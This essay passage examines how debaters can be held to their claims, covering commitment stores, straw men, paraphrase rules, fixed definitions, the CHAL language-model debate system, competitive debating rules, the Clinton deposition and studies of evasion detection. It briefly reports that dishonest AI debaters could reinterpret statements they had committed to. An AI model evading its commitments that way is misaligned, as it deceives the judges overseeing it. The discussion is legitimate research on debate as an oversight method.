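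Robert Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, treats making a claim as taking on a commitment that other people then keep track of. A speaker acknowledges some commitments, and others follow from those. Anyone who accepts that Kant revered Hamann, and that Hamann was the Magus of the North, is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if they have never considered it. This is a good reason to let an attacker draw out consequences. But the speaker in this example accepts both premises, whereas Pierre never accepted "Londres is London".

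Brandom gives the example of a prosecutor who ignores this difference and says, "The defense attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The defence attorney protests that what he believes is that the man who just testified is a trustworthy witness. The prosecutor agrees, and adds that the evidence shows this man is a pathological liar.

According to Brandom, the two lawyers are reporting the same belief in two ways. A *de dicto* report (Latin for "about what is said") uses terms the believer would acknowledge. A *de re* report ("about the thing") can use any description the reporter accepts, even if the believer does not. To report the claim fairly, the prosecutor should have said that the defence attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. That wording makes the prosecutor responsible for "pathological liar" and the defence attorney responsible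 for "trustworthy".

An attacker can use the prosecutor's trick to manufacture a contradiction. Take again the case in which both sides require five years for "durable", but the defender expects the lower tax rate to last six years and the attacker expects one. The attacker says, "You claim that a one-year tax cut is durable, and you also accept that no one-year tax cut is durable." It sounds like a complete refutation. Let $r$ be the relief, $L(x)$ mean that $x$ is durable and $Y(x)$ that $x$ lasts only one year. The defender's store contains

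$$L(r), \qquad \forall x\,\big(Y(x) \to \neg L(x)\big)$$

These are consistent. The contradiction also needs $Y(r)$, the claim that this relief will last only one year. Only the attacker accepts $Y(r)$, so the attacker has to prove it to win.

A debater should be allowed to report an opponent's claim in different terms, because listeners often can't use a report in the original ones. In one of Brandom's examples, a shaman says that people can prevent malaria by drinking a liquor distilled from the bark of a certain tree. Someone who doesn't know the tree can't assess this, but can if told that the shaman is talking about quinine. A judge who knows less than the debaters will often need the same help. The attacker only has to make the added premise explicit, for instance by saying, "The defender calls this relief durable, and I say that it will last one year."

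Brandom thinks scare quotes have the reverse effect. When a politician praises "patriotic freedom fighters" for liberating a village, an opponent can reply that those "patriotic freedom fighters" massacred everyone in it. The opponent is responsible for the accusation but not for the description. The defender who was asked about a "giveaway" could use scare quotes in the same way.

### The straw man

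An attacker may also misattribute a commitment to the defender because it is easier to refute than the real one. This is the *straw man* fallacy. Oswald and Lewiński (2014) define it by its purpose, which is to refute an opponent, and its form, which is to misrepresent the opponent's position, for example by misquoting them or quoting them selectively.

In *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, Walton and Macagno (2019) discuss a simple example from a textbook. A concerned citizen argues for a ban on advertising beer and wine on radio and television, because the advertisements encourage teenagers to drink. A representative of the alcohol industry replies that you can't get people to give up drinking, since they have been doing it for thousands of years. The citizen never proposed that people should give up drinking. Walton and Macagno add that the reply still has some value, because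 if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody can get teenagers to stop either. The representative could have made that point as his own argument.

The attacker can also misreport a premise. In another of their examples, someone argues against a government's social policies by citing "a number of scientific studies", including a recent one, and the opponent mocks them for relying on just one study. The attacker can also treat a rule with known exceptions as if it had none. For example, someone explains that a parliamentary motion failed despite a majority because too few members were present, and the opponent laments that majority rule no longer applies. Changing "deficits normally bring fines" to "deficits always bring fines" misreports a hedged concession in the same way.

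Walton and Macagno connect the fallacy to a common and often reasonable form of argument: someone has said one thing, people who say that are generally committed to a second thing, so this person is too. One can question the middle step, the linking premise, by asking what the person actually said, whether anything else they said suggests otherwise, and whether this case is an exception to the general rule.

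Walton and Macagno's nine-step test for a suspected straw man is essentially to find the original words and compare them with the version under attack. If nobody has produced the original words, the attacker has to find some, or the attack fails. If the words exist, the question is whether the two versions are close enough to equivalent. Walton and Macagno don't specify how close that is, and they allow a better reading of the original to overturn the result.

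A dispute between two British historians shows how hard it can be to compare a paraphrase with the original. In 1961 Hugh Trevor-Roper wrote a scathing review of A. J. P. Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War. Taylor replied with an eleven-row table, with Trevor-Roper's version of Taylor's views on the left and Taylor's own words on the right. In one row, Trevor-Roper claimed that Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands". In the passage beside it, Taylor had written that the British tried to balance firmness and conciliation and struck the wrong balance. He didn't call the demands modest there or say that anyone should have conceded them.

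Trevor-Roper answered that he had been summarising a thesis spread over many passages, so no single quotation could match it. He was right that an accurate summary may not match any one sentence in the original, and Taylor's table made the comparison look more decisive than it was. But a summary of many passages is also harder to check, and Trevor-Roper did not discuss this row in his reply. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, likewise treat ambiguity as something to deal with before holding a speaker to a specific claim.

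Suppose the rules of a debate forbade defenders to refuse a paraphrase, to stop them from quibbling. The industry representative would only have to say, "So you want people to give up drinking", and the citizen would be committed to that claim. The more a paraphrase distorted the original claim, the easier it would be to refute, so attackers would have a reason to distort. They could also distort a claim unintentionally, since people naturally restate claims using their own assumptions. If the rule covered only fair paraphrases, someone would still have to decide which ones were fair.

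### Four rules for substitution

The rules could forbid an attacker from replacing a statement the defender has accepted with a paraphrase, or they could allow only paraphrases that follow logically from the statement, only those the defender has agreed to, or any that the judge accepts.

| The attacker may use | What the attacker can prove | How the defender can escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact words only | a conflict between sentences in the same words | by refusing every synonym |
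| Logical equivalents | also conflicts that appear after rearranging "not", "and" and "if" | by disputing any link that depends on what other words mean |
| Equivalents the defender has acknowledged | a conflict by the defender's own standards | by refusing to acknowledge even obvious equivalents |
| Equivalents the judge accepts | whatever conflict the judge can be persuaded to see | by relying on the judge not to recognise a true equivalence |

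An exact-words rule, which appears to protect defenders, would count Peter as contradicting himself because his store contains both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent", even though he made an honest mistake about how many men there were. The rule also doesn't address cases where a word like "durable" changes its sense between two statements.

A defender who is only fairly confident of a statement may have little confidence in a logically equivalent paraphrase. In classical logic, "if there is a deficit, there will be a fine" is equivalent to "if there is no fine, there is no deficit". Suppose that, of 100 equally likely futures, 90 have a deficit, 81 of those 90 also have a fine, and the remaining 10 futures have neither. A fine is then 90% likely given a deficit, but the absence of a deficit is only about 53% likely given no fine, because only 10 of the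 19 futures without a fine have no deficit.

Some logical equivalents of a statement are also unrecognisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument in which Church turns any statement into an equivalent one about an empty set. By that method, "there will be a deficit" becomes "the set of things that are identical to themselves and such that there will be no deficit is empty". A defender can balk at this without being evasive. Mackenzie's rules deal with the problem by binding a player only to what follows immediately, so the attacker has to go through the intermediate steps.

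The third rule fits what a refutation by contradiction is meant to show, because every premise comes from the defender. It handles Pierre correctly, since he isn't bound until he accepts that Londres is London. But a stubborn defender could keep denying that Londres is London even when shown an atlas, or deny that a fine is a financial penalty.

The fourth rule deals with that defender but depends on the judge. Brandom mentions a student who makes a claim about the largest number that is not the sum of the squares of distinct primes. A dishonest defender could deny that this number is 17,163, and few judges would know that it is. Judges can also accept too much. An attacker might move from "results in" to "leads to", then to "opens the way to", and finally to "allows", with each change small enough to pass. A judge who compared the last version with the first would see that the claims differ,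 so the store should keep the original words next to every paraphrase.

The third and fourth rules probably work best together. The attacker proposes a paraphrase, and the defender either accepts it or describes a case in which either the original statement or the paraphrase would be true and the other false. The judge then decides whether the case is a real possibility. Like the elimination test for verbal disputes, this makes the debaters describe a difference in the world instead of arguing over wording.

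The citizen can easily describe such a case, in which the advertisements stop and adults go on drinking. A defender who accepts "a deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine" but refuses "a deficit results in a fine" can describe a deficit that Brussels decides to overlook. Someone who refuses to replace "fine" with "financial penalty" will struggle to find any such case. The defender can describe one for the concession about what voters believe, in which the voters have never heard of the two-year definition.

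Pierre would describe a pretty Londres and an ugly London, which seems possible to him. The judge should then ask the attacker for evidence that Londres and London are the same city and, if the evidence is good, enter the paraphrase even if Pierre still objects. The judge should treat the student's number the same way, but a judge who can't follow the proof will have to leave the paraphrase out.

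## Does fixing definitions in advance make premises binding?

Suppose the attacker and the defender agree, before either has said anything about taxes, that a tax relief $x$ is "durable" if the lower rate stays in force for at least two years. Both commitment stores then contain

$$\text{Durable}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{years}(x) \ge 2$$

If the rules treat a definition set in advance as what Krabbe calls a fixed concession, neither side may withdraw it. The attacker can then use it as a linking premise without arguing for it, and a defender who has promised durable relief can't later say they meant relief lasting six months.

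A definition fixed in advance can commit a defender to what a premise means, but not to accepting it. Under the definition, the premise that a fine rules out a durable relief means that if Brussels imposes a fine, the lower rate will be gone in less than two years. The defender may still deny this forecast, so the attacker can't take the premise as granted.

Whether fixing definitions in advance makes premises binding depends on the details. The rule has to say who writes the definitions, who may contest them and until when, whether anyone may revise them, and who decides whether a later statement falls under them. The last point is easy to overlook. The OpenAI team found that dishonest debaters could reinterpret a statement they had committed to in advance, and they could reinterpret a definition in the same way.

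### Definitions in CHAL

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system in which language models debate contested questions such as whether free will exists. Each model argues from an assigned outlook. In the main experiments, an "Empiricist" debated a "Supernaturalist".

Each model keeps a structured record of its position, much like a commitment store that the debater writes for itself. Assumptions and evidence depend on definitions, claims depend on assumptions and evidence, and the thesis depends on the claims. A definition entry contains the term, its meaning, a strength between 0 and 1, a reason for that strength, a list of the assumptions and evidence that use the term, and a status of active, revised or retracted.

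Giovannelli and Kent include these definitions to prevent two models from agreeing or disagreeing only in words. But each model writes its own definitions, and the rules don't require them to match. A definition of "free will" therefore limits what the model that wrote it can argue, but doesn't settle what the debate is about.

An entry can't be stronger than the weakest entry it rests on. If $\text{dep}(v)$ is the set of entries that $v$ depends on, then

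$$s_v \le \min_{u \in \text{dep}(v)} s_u$$

With the default settings, the strength of a thesis with $n$ claims of average strength $\bar{s}$ is

$$s_\theta = \bar{s} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

An opponent can weaken a whole case by attacking the definition of one word. Suppose a thesis rests on three claims, each with a strength of 0.9, which gives the thesis a strength of 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. The assumptions behind all three claims depend on the same definition of "durable". If a successful challenge lowers that definition to 0.5, the assumptions and claims also fall to 0.5, and the thesis falls to 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375.

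This may not be the right penalty. CHAL treats strengths as probabilities, so a claim at 0.9 has about a 10% chance of being wrong. A definition isn't right or wrong in the way a forecast is. A dispute over whether two years is long enough to be durable is a good reason to doubt "the relief will be durable", but not to doubt that the lower rate will last three years. A model can protect the forecast by stating it without the word "durable", as in Chalmers's method of elimination. It would still have to cite some definition, perhaps of "tax rate", because every assumption and piece of evidence needs at least one. The penalty may therefore have the useful effect of keeping disputed words out of the evidence.

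The cap can also be too high. By Edgington's rule, someone who is 90% sure of each of three assumptions may be only 70% sure of a claim that needs all three, but CHAL would allow the claim a strength of 0.9.

### Challenging and revising a definition

CHAL has a stage called cross-examination, but the challenger questions the current opponent and not a saved copy. It attacks the opponent's record as it stood at the end of the previous round, and must choose its line of attack from a list. The challenger can object that a definition:

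- is too broad or too narrow
- uses the term it is supposed to define
- runs two concepts together
- presupposes the conclusion

It can also object that a key term changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion.

The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers it, and may propose changes to its record. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rules for one side or leaves the matter unresolved. The changes take effect only after the ruling, so a defender can't escape a challenge by rewriting the definition under attack.

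Between rounds, however, the models may revise or retract definitions and add new ones. They can't raise an existing entry's strength at will. Surviving a challenge adds only 0.02, up to a total of 0.15 above the original value. But a model whose three claims are stuck at 0.5 can write a new definition and base a new claim on it at 0.9. This raises the average to 0.6 and the thesis to 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48. Three such new claims would raise the thesis to 0.6, close to the original 0.675, without the model ever having to defend the old definition. The opponent can attack the new entries in the next round, if there is one.

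Giovannelli and Kent print several of the adjudicator's rulings from debates about free will. Three of them concern the meaning of words.

In one exchange, the Supernaturalist had claimed that the existence of moral responsibility in human societies implies free will. The Empiricist objected that people hold corporations and AI systems responsible while accepting that these are deterministic. The Supernaturalist answered that it meant responsibility in the sense of what someone ultimately deserves. The adjudicator called this an evasion, since neither the claim nor the premises behind it had mentioned desert, and scored the exchange 0.9 to 0.4 for the Empiricist. The Supernaturalist could add the narrower meaning to its record afterwards, but too late to affect that exchange. The ruling follows the written record but seems hard on the Supernaturalist, because holding a corporation responsible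 doesn't show that it *is* responsible in every sense, and the adjudicator didn't ask the Empiricist which sense it was using. If the claim had come with a definition of "moral responsibility", both sides would have had to use it.

Another ruling shows that writing a definition down isn't enough. During a debate the Empiricist added the principle that a statement *about the physical world* is meaningful only if someone can test it empirically. The Supernaturalist objected that nobody can test the principle itself, so by its own standard it is meaningless. The Empiricist replied that the principle was a rule about meaning and not a factual claim. The adjudicator ruled for the Supernaturalist, 0.9 to 0.3, because it found no such exemption in the definition. But compare the definition with the adjudicator's version of it. Let $P(s)$ mean that a statement $s$ is about the physical world, $M(s)$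 that it is meaningful and $T(s)$ that it is testable:

$$\text{as written: } \forall s\,\big(P(s) \wedge M(s) \to T(s)\big) \qquad \text{as judged: } \forall s\,\big(M(s) \leftrightarrow T(s)\big)$$

The adjudicator enforced a different definition from the one on the record by leaving out "about the physical world", much as Euthydemus ignored Socrates' "that I know". With those words included, the principle doesn't apply to itself, because it is about which statements have meaning rather than about the physical world. The Empiricist could have pointed out the omission but didn't.

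In the third ruling, the Empiricist defined one kind of free will as responding to reasons without external compulsion, then cited experiments in which people changed their decisions when the reasons changed. The Supernaturalist called this circular. The adjudicator disagreed, 0.8 to 0.2, accepting the Empiricist's comparison with defining water as H₂O and then testing a sample for it. The adjudicator was right that the argument isn't circular, but the debaters disagreed about what counts as free will, as they did not about water. The Supernaturalist believed in choices that nothing determines in advance, and evidence that people respond to reasons neither supports nor refutes that belief. The Supernaturalist would have done better to object that the definition presupposed the conclusion, which CHAL's list of attacks allows.

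The experiments provide little evidence about whether definitions hold debaters to their words. The main one compared three sets of ten debates, each five rounds long, with OpenAI's o4-mini playing both debaters and the adjudicator. Each debater started with five definitions and finished with an average of between 6.9 and 8.7, excluding retracted ones. So the models kept defining terms during the debates, but the counts don't show how often they changed a meaning to avoid an objection.

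The experiment varied the adjudicator's standard. The Empiricist did better in eight of ten debates when the adjudicator judged by logic alone, and the Supernaturalist did better in nine of ten when it judged by ethics alone. Under the ethics standard, 73.2% of challenges went unresolved, compared with 7.8% under the logic standard, because most of the disputes had no ethical content. The other experiments changed the number of debaters or the topic. None compared debates with and without definitions, or prevented the models from revising them.

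### Definitions in competitive debating

Student debaters have long argued under definitions that one side writes. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), two teams support a motion and two oppose it, and they learn the motion fifteen minutes before the debate starts. The first speaker in favour defines it. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the teams must then debate the motion as defined, even if they understood the words differently. The second team in favour, which had no part in writing the definition, must also argue consistently with it.

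The opposing side can attack the definition as invalid on only two grounds. It may be literally inconsistent with the motion, as when a team defines tolls on "all roads" as tolls on major motorways. Or it may exclude many cases that the motion would naturally cover, as when a team that has to defend replacing prisons with community service limits this to young, non-violent offenders. Debaters call an invalid definition a "squirrel". The first opposing speaker must challenge it, either in their own speech or by interrupting the speech that defines the motion. After that, nobody may change the subject of the debate unless the position is true or false by definition, or is impossible or unconscionable to argue.

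A vague definition is still valid. The opponents may ask for details, criticise the lack of them, or argue from a reasonable reading of the definition, but they can't substitute one they prefer. The manual gives examples for the motion "This House would allow prisoners to vote".

| The first team's definition | The opponents' objection | What the judge should conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoners may take part in elections. | This would let children in prison vote. | The objection is unreasonable and earns no credit. |
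| Prisoners may take part in elections. | The definition is illegitimate, because it might include murderers. | The definition is acceptable, but the opponents may argue that murderers shouldn't vote. |
| Prisoners with less than a week left to serve may vote. | This is unfairly narrow, but we will oppose it anyway. | The objection is correct, and the first team should lose credit. |
| Wrongfully accused prisoners may vote after their release. | No actual prisoner would vote, so we will oppose votes for real prisoners. | The debate continues under the opponents' definition. |

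The case of the murderers is the most useful for refutation by contradiction. The first team's second speaker says that the policy *obviously* doesn't extend to murderers, but the manual rejects this because nothing in the definition made it obvious. Since the team left the point undefined, its opponents may adopt any reasonable reading, but not an absurd one. Likewise, in the tax dispute, a defender who promised "durable" relief without saying how long it would last would have to answer an attacker who took it to mean a few years, but not one who took it to mean a century.

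Judges at the championships consider only the objections to a definition that teams raise. They don't punish a team merely for arguing about a definition, but speeches last seven minutes, so a team that quibbles over a reasonable definition has less time for arguments that could win. WUDC also calls formal challenges a last resort. In guidance on defining motions, Stockley says that debates over whose definition is correct "make a mockery of what debating seeks to achieve".

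American policy debate gives the opposing side more freedom. One team proposes a plan under a fixed resolution, and the other can argue that the plan isn't "topical", meaning it falls outside the resolution. The opponents typically define a word in the resolution, show that the plan doesn't fit, and argue that their definition is better for debate. If they persuade the judge, they can win the round however good the plan is. This discourages teams from straying off the subject, but it also gives opponents a reason to look for a word to dispute when they have no answer to the plan.

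### The Clinton deposition

On 17 January 1998, President Bill Clinton testified under oath in a civil lawsuit brought by Paula Jones, who had worked for the state of Arkansas while he was governor and had accused him of sexual harassment. Judge Susan Webber Wright had ruled that Jones's lawyers were entitled to information about any state or federal employees with whom Clinton had had sexual relations since May 1986.

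The lawyers brought a written definition of "sexual relations". In the public portions of the transcript that Famous Trials reproduces, one of them told Wright that he was trying to avoid asking "a number of very salacious questions" and that he had taken the wording from a federal rule he believed Clinton had signed. Wright struck all but the first part of the definition. As she later quoted it in *Jones v. Clinton* (1999), that part covered anyone who knowingly "engages in or causes" contact with certain listed parts of the body "of any person", with intent to arouse or gratify sexual desire.

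A lawyer then asked Clinton whether he had ever had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, under the definition "as modified by the Court". Clinton's lawyer objected that Clinton might not remember the definition. Wright said it was short and the lawyers could show it to him. Clinton answered that he had never had sexual relations or an affair with Lewinsky.

In August he told a grand jury that he and Lewinsky had had "inappropriate intimate contact", but not sexual relations as he understood the definition. He said that he had not directly touched the listed parts of her body with the required intent, and that the definition didn't cover what she had done to him. Wright observed that on this reading, Lewinsky could have been having sex with Clinton while he wasn't having sex with her. The definition can also be read less favourably to him, since "any person"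 can include Clinton himself and it also covered someone who "causes" the contact. The lawyers had written the definition to remove an ambiguity, but Clinton based his defence on its wording.

The definition also did not apply to everything Clinton was asked. A month before the deposition, he had answered "None" to a written question about sexual relations with federal employees that did not define the term. At the deposition he also denied an "extramarital sexual affair" and called Lewinsky's sworn denial of a "sexual relationship" "absolutely true". He had a separate defence for "sexual relations" in its ordinary sense, telling the grand jury that most Americans take the phrase to mean mainly intercourse.

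In April 1999, Wright held Clinton in civil contempt of court, the first time a court had done so to a president. She found that his denials of sexual relations were intentionally false "notwithstanding tortured definitions and interpretations" of the term. She also found that he lied when he testified that he couldn't recall being alone with Lewinsky, a finding that didn't depend on how the term was defined. She ordered him to pay the expenses his conduct had caused Jones's side and $1,202 for the court's travel, and referred him to the body that disciplined Arkansas lawyers.

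Wright didn't rule on how to read the definition. She thought an extended analysis unnecessary because Clinton had publicly admitted misleading people and the record made the falsehoods clear. She was enforcing her order to provide information, so she could ask whether Clinton's answers, taken together, had complied with it. In Bronston's case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a literally true answer could be perjury. A debate judge's position is more like Wright's. The rules would even have let her treat the disputed facts as established, much as a debate judge might enter a premise in the store of a defender who evaded it. She said she would have considered this if the lawsuit hadn't already ended.

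The lawyers might have done better to ask about particular acts instead of using a definition. The definition replaced several specific questions, so one disputed phrase affected the answer to all of them. Clinton could still have refused to answer specific questions or answered them falsely, but the meaning of "sexual relations" would have mattered much less.

### Words inside the definition

Any definition contains words that a debater can dispute. For example, a debater can dispute whether a lower rate is "in force" when a surcharge cancels the savings. Defining those words introduces more words to dispute, so the attacker seems to face another regress of linking premises.

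The attacker doesn't need to define every word completely. The refutation uses only a few terms, and their definitions need to be only precise enough for the facts in dispute. For example, if nobody expects a surcharge, the debaters don't need to settle whether one would make the relief less durable. Debaters who tried to define every word in advance would waste most of their effort on questions that never come up.

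Defining only the terms the refutation uses is difficult because only the attacker knows which ones those are. An attacker who asks for a definition of "fine" before the debate reveals part of the plan. The two sides could instead define the terms of the thesis at the start and the terms of each later premise when the attacker proposes it, before the defender answers. The defender would still commit to a meaning before seeing the contradiction, and the attacker wouldn't have to reveal the plan early.

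### Borderline cases

However precise a definition is, it can meet a case that nobody had in mind. The two sides can find some of these in advance by trying the definition on examples. Suppose they sort three possible reliefs before the debate:

| Possible relief | Attacker | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lower rate lasts ten years, with no other tax rises. | durable | durable |
| The government restores the old rate after six months. | not durable | not durable |
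| The lower rate lasts three years, but after one year a surcharge takes back the whole gain. | not durable | durable |

They agree on the first two cases, so the definition works for those. The third shows that they understand "in force" differently, and they can amend the definition before anyone gains by leaving it as it is. The agreed cases go into the commitment stores along with the definition. If the defender later says that a six-month relief is durable, the attacker only has to point to the second row.

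A new case may still fall between the examples. Suppose the government suspends the lower rate for three months, then restores it. The judge must decide which agreed case this most resembles, and the two sides will disagree about that too. But that question is narrower than what "durable" means, and it often won't matter. If the defender expects the lower rate to last six unbroken years and the attacker expects it to last one, neither forecast depends on how to count a suspension. When the case does matter, the judge can ask the defender which part of the premise they accept, as Rule 36 requires of a party that qualifies its answer.

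### Who benefits from an early definition?

Whoever writes a definition can build the result into it. If the attacker defines a durable relief as one that the government pays for without running a deficit, the stores contain $R \to \neg D$ before the debate begins, where $R$ stands for the durable relief and $D$ for the deficit. Once the defender concedes that the relief will produce a deficit, $R \to D$, the thesis $R$ is refuted without any mention of a fine. If the defender writes the definition, "durable" may mean only that the lower rate stays in the tax code. The attacker's last premise, that a fine rules out a durable relief, is then false unless the fine leads the government to repeal the rate. Neither definition changes what anyone expects to happen to taxes.

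The championship's ban on squirrels would rule out the attacker's definition, because that definition excludes every long-lasting tax cut that a government pays for by borrowing. The defender's definition includes reliefs that leave households with nothing, so an opponent in CHAL could attack it as too broad. Both objections depend on the judge knowing roughly how people ordinarily use the word. That is a safe assumption for "durable", but much less safe for a technical term, where a judge may not recognise a slanted definition.

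For such terms, it's better if whoever writes the definition doesn't know which side it will help. The two debaters could agree on it before learning which of them will defend the thesis, as the medieval parties to *institutio* agreed on a new meaning before the replies began. This would be easy to arrange in a debate between copies of one model, since the debaters start out identical and the organisers can assign the sides afterwards. It would be harder with people whose opinions are known, since they can usually guess which definition will suit them.

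## Do judges notice a changed question, and do language models keep to a claim when it is reworded?

A rule that penalises evasion works only if the judge notices the evasion. The attacker can quote an open refusal, but has no refusal to quote when the defender smoothly answers a slightly different question. Refuting a debater by contradiction also relies on honest debaters giving the same answer when the attacker rewords a claim. If they often don't, a contradiction is weak evidence that a debater is dishonest.

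Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly with mock political debates, interviews and surveys rather than AI debates.

### Do listeners notice a dodge?

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute video of a mock political debate. In one version the moderator asked the second speaker about universal health care, and in the other about illegal drug use. The speaker gave the same answer about health care in both. The viewers then had to say which of four questions the moderator had asked him.

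When the moderator's question was about health care, 85% of viewers correctly identified it. When it was about drugs, only 45% did, and 40% thought the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was recognizably about health care, since 94% of a separate group who only read it matched it to the health-care question.

Viewers noticed dodges more often when the experimenters told them to watch for them. In a later experiment with 288 people, showing some viewers the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered helped even more.

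| Viewers who heard the drug question | Share who recalled it |
| --- | --- |
| First experiment, no special instruction | 39% |
| First experiment, instruction to notice whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| First experiment, instruction to notice whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Later experiment, question not on screen | 39% |
| Later experiment, question on screen | 88% |

Guessing alone would give 25%, so the low figures show very poor recall. But the figures vary a good deal between experiments. In another of the four, 67% of viewers of the same clip recalled the drug question without any help. So the large effect of showing the question is more reliable than any single estimate of how often people miss a dodge.

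Viewers rated a speaker lower when they noticed him dodging a question. In an experiment with 243 people, the speaker talked about health care when the moderator asked about the War on Terror, and 70% of viewers recalled the question. His average rating for qualities such as honesty and likeability was 2.75 out of 6. He averaged 3.28 when he dodged a question about drugs and 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

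Viewers can rate a speaker who dodges a question higher than one who answers it. Rogers and Norton had the speaker give his health-care answer to the health-care question while stumbling and saying "um". Viewers rated him 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he fluently dodged the drug question. An honest defender who has to stop and work out which sense of "durable" the attacker means may therefore be rated lower than one who fluently dodges.

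A debate could copy the on-screen question by keeping the attacker's exact words next to the defender's reply. A summary wouldn't be enough, because it can be too vague to show a change in wording. Rogers and Norton point out that television captions such as "the economy" may be vague enough to help a speaker dodge the question. Similarly, a caption reading "deficits and fines" would fit both "a deficit results in a fine" and "a deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine".

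It is hard to say how well a debate judge would notice a changed question. The judge reads a transcript and has an attacker pointing out every dodge, which should help. But the viewers missed a change of topic from drugs to health care, and the change from "results in" to "allows" is much smaller.

### Replies that only look like answers

Noticing that a reply is on topic doesn't tell the judge what the defender has conceded. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) describes an experiment in which 474 students each read one short exchange containing a yes-or-no question. The researchers used 27 replies of three types:

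- An open refusal. A professor asks a student whether he did all the reading, and he says, "I don't know."
- An indirect answer. The student says, "I got through a lot of it."
- An evasion. Diane asks Sam whether he is worried about a project his boss is running, and Sam praises his boss for standing behind his work.

The students rated evasions as more relevant, responsive and reasonable than open refusals. They rated indirect answers as more relevant than evasions, but no more responsive or reasonable. They also chose whether each reply meant "yes", "no" or "I am not going to answer you now" (each worded to fit the exchange). They tended to read indirect answers as "no" more often than the other replies, while evasions didn't make any particular reading more likely.

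The researchers conclude that an evasion stops an inquiry because the questioner thinks they have an answer and moves on. Their data only partly support this. The students rated all three types of reply below neutral, and for every type the most common reading was "I am not going to answer you now". The type of reply had only a small effect on which reading they chose. Many students therefore saw that Sam was avoiding the question, though they had the question and the reply in front of them, like the viewers who could see the question on the screen. The researchers did not test whether a questioner would have moved on.

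The experiment suggests a simple check for a debate judge. After each reply, the judge tries to write down the statement that should go into the defender's commitment store. If the judge can't, the attacker should ask again before moving to the next premise.

### Can language models detect evasion?

In many AI debates the judge is a language model. The best-known test of whether such models recognise evasive answers uses interviews with four American presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Konstantinos Thomas and other researchers introduced the dataset in 2024. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition based on it.

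The dataset contains about 3,400 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews. Annotators gave each answer one of nine labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, sorts these labels into the three classes below, shown with example replies to the question "Will the deficit result in a fine?"

| Class | Labels | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear reply | explicit | "Yes, it will." |
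| Ambivalent | implicit, general, dodging, deflection, partial answer | "Brussels takes deficits very seriously." |
| Clear non-reply | declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification | "What do you mean by 'result in'?" |

Annotators don't always agree on the labels. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), another team's paper, gives their agreement as 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could almost always tell a clear reply from a clear non-reply (0.97), but had more trouble telling either from an ambivalent answer (0.65 and 0.71).

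The competition scored systems by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each class, macro-F1 combines the share of the system's labels for that class that were right with the share of that class's answers the system found, then averages the results over the classes. On 237 new question-and-answer pairs, the best system scored 0.89 for the three classes, compared with 0.68 for the organisers' best baseline. For the nine labels, the best score was 0.68, which only equalled the baseline.

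The winning team first chose one of the nine labels for each answer and then looked up its class, which worked better than choosing among the three classes directly. It may also help a debate judge to ask what exactly a reply did before deciding whether it was an answer. All five top systems used large language models with elaborate instructions, and the second-place system used GPT-5.2 to check its doubtful verdicts.

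These scores are somewhat inflated, because a system got credit for matching any one of an answer's annotators. Averages also don't show which mistakes a system makes, but *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives more detail on the system that came third. On the 308 practice examples, its first stage recognised 78% of ambivalent answers and 84% of clear replies. Adding a second stage raised recognition of ambivalent answers to 87% but lowered recognition of clear replies to 68%. (On the final test, the second stage did improve the combined score for every class.) A debate judge that made the same trade-off would catch more evasions but would also doubt almost a third of plain answers.

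A system that scores well may still judge unfairly a defender who objects to wording, because the dataset puts someone who asks what a question means in the same class as someone who refuses to answer it. That makes sense for measuring how much a president disclosed, but in a debate the request may be honest. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating the labels as evidence of dishonesty. They also cite earlier research in which politicians gave explicit replies to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people, so people who aren't politicians also often don't reply explicitly.

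Requests for clarification are also rare in the dataset, at about 3% of answers, so the competition provides little evidence of how well models handle them. Model judges can also be affected by the order in which they see candidates. In a test in *EvasionBench* (2026), a dataset of managers' answers to questions about company earnings, randomising that order shifted the win rate by 5.1%. A model that judges whether "allows" amounts to "results in" should probably see the two statements in both orders.

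### How often do honest people misunderstand a plain question?

Survey researchers have measured how often people with no reason to evade a question misunderstand it. Official surveys are useful for this because each term has a published definition that respondents usually don't see. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) had interviewers ask 227 Americans the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. Five questions were about their homes and five about purchases, such as whether they had bought household furniture in the past year.

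In the first round, the interviewers read out each question and refused to explain it. If someone asked what a word meant, the interviewer could say "Whatever it means to you", which is roughly what Euthydemus told Socrates. In the second round, 118 people had the same kind of interview, and the other 109 had interviewers who could explain the official definitions in their own words.

One respondent in the study first told an interviewer that five people lived in the home, while wondering aloud about a sister at college. A second interviewer explained that the survey didn't count people who were away at school, and the respondent changed the answer to four, though neither answer was dishonest.

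| | No explanations in second interview | Explanations in second interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that changed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Listed purchases that fit the official definition | 57% | 95% |
| Median length of second interview | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

Without explanations, more than four in ten of the purchases people listed didn't belong. For example, people counted petrol and hotel bills as moving expenses, although the survey's definition covered only fees paid to professional movers.

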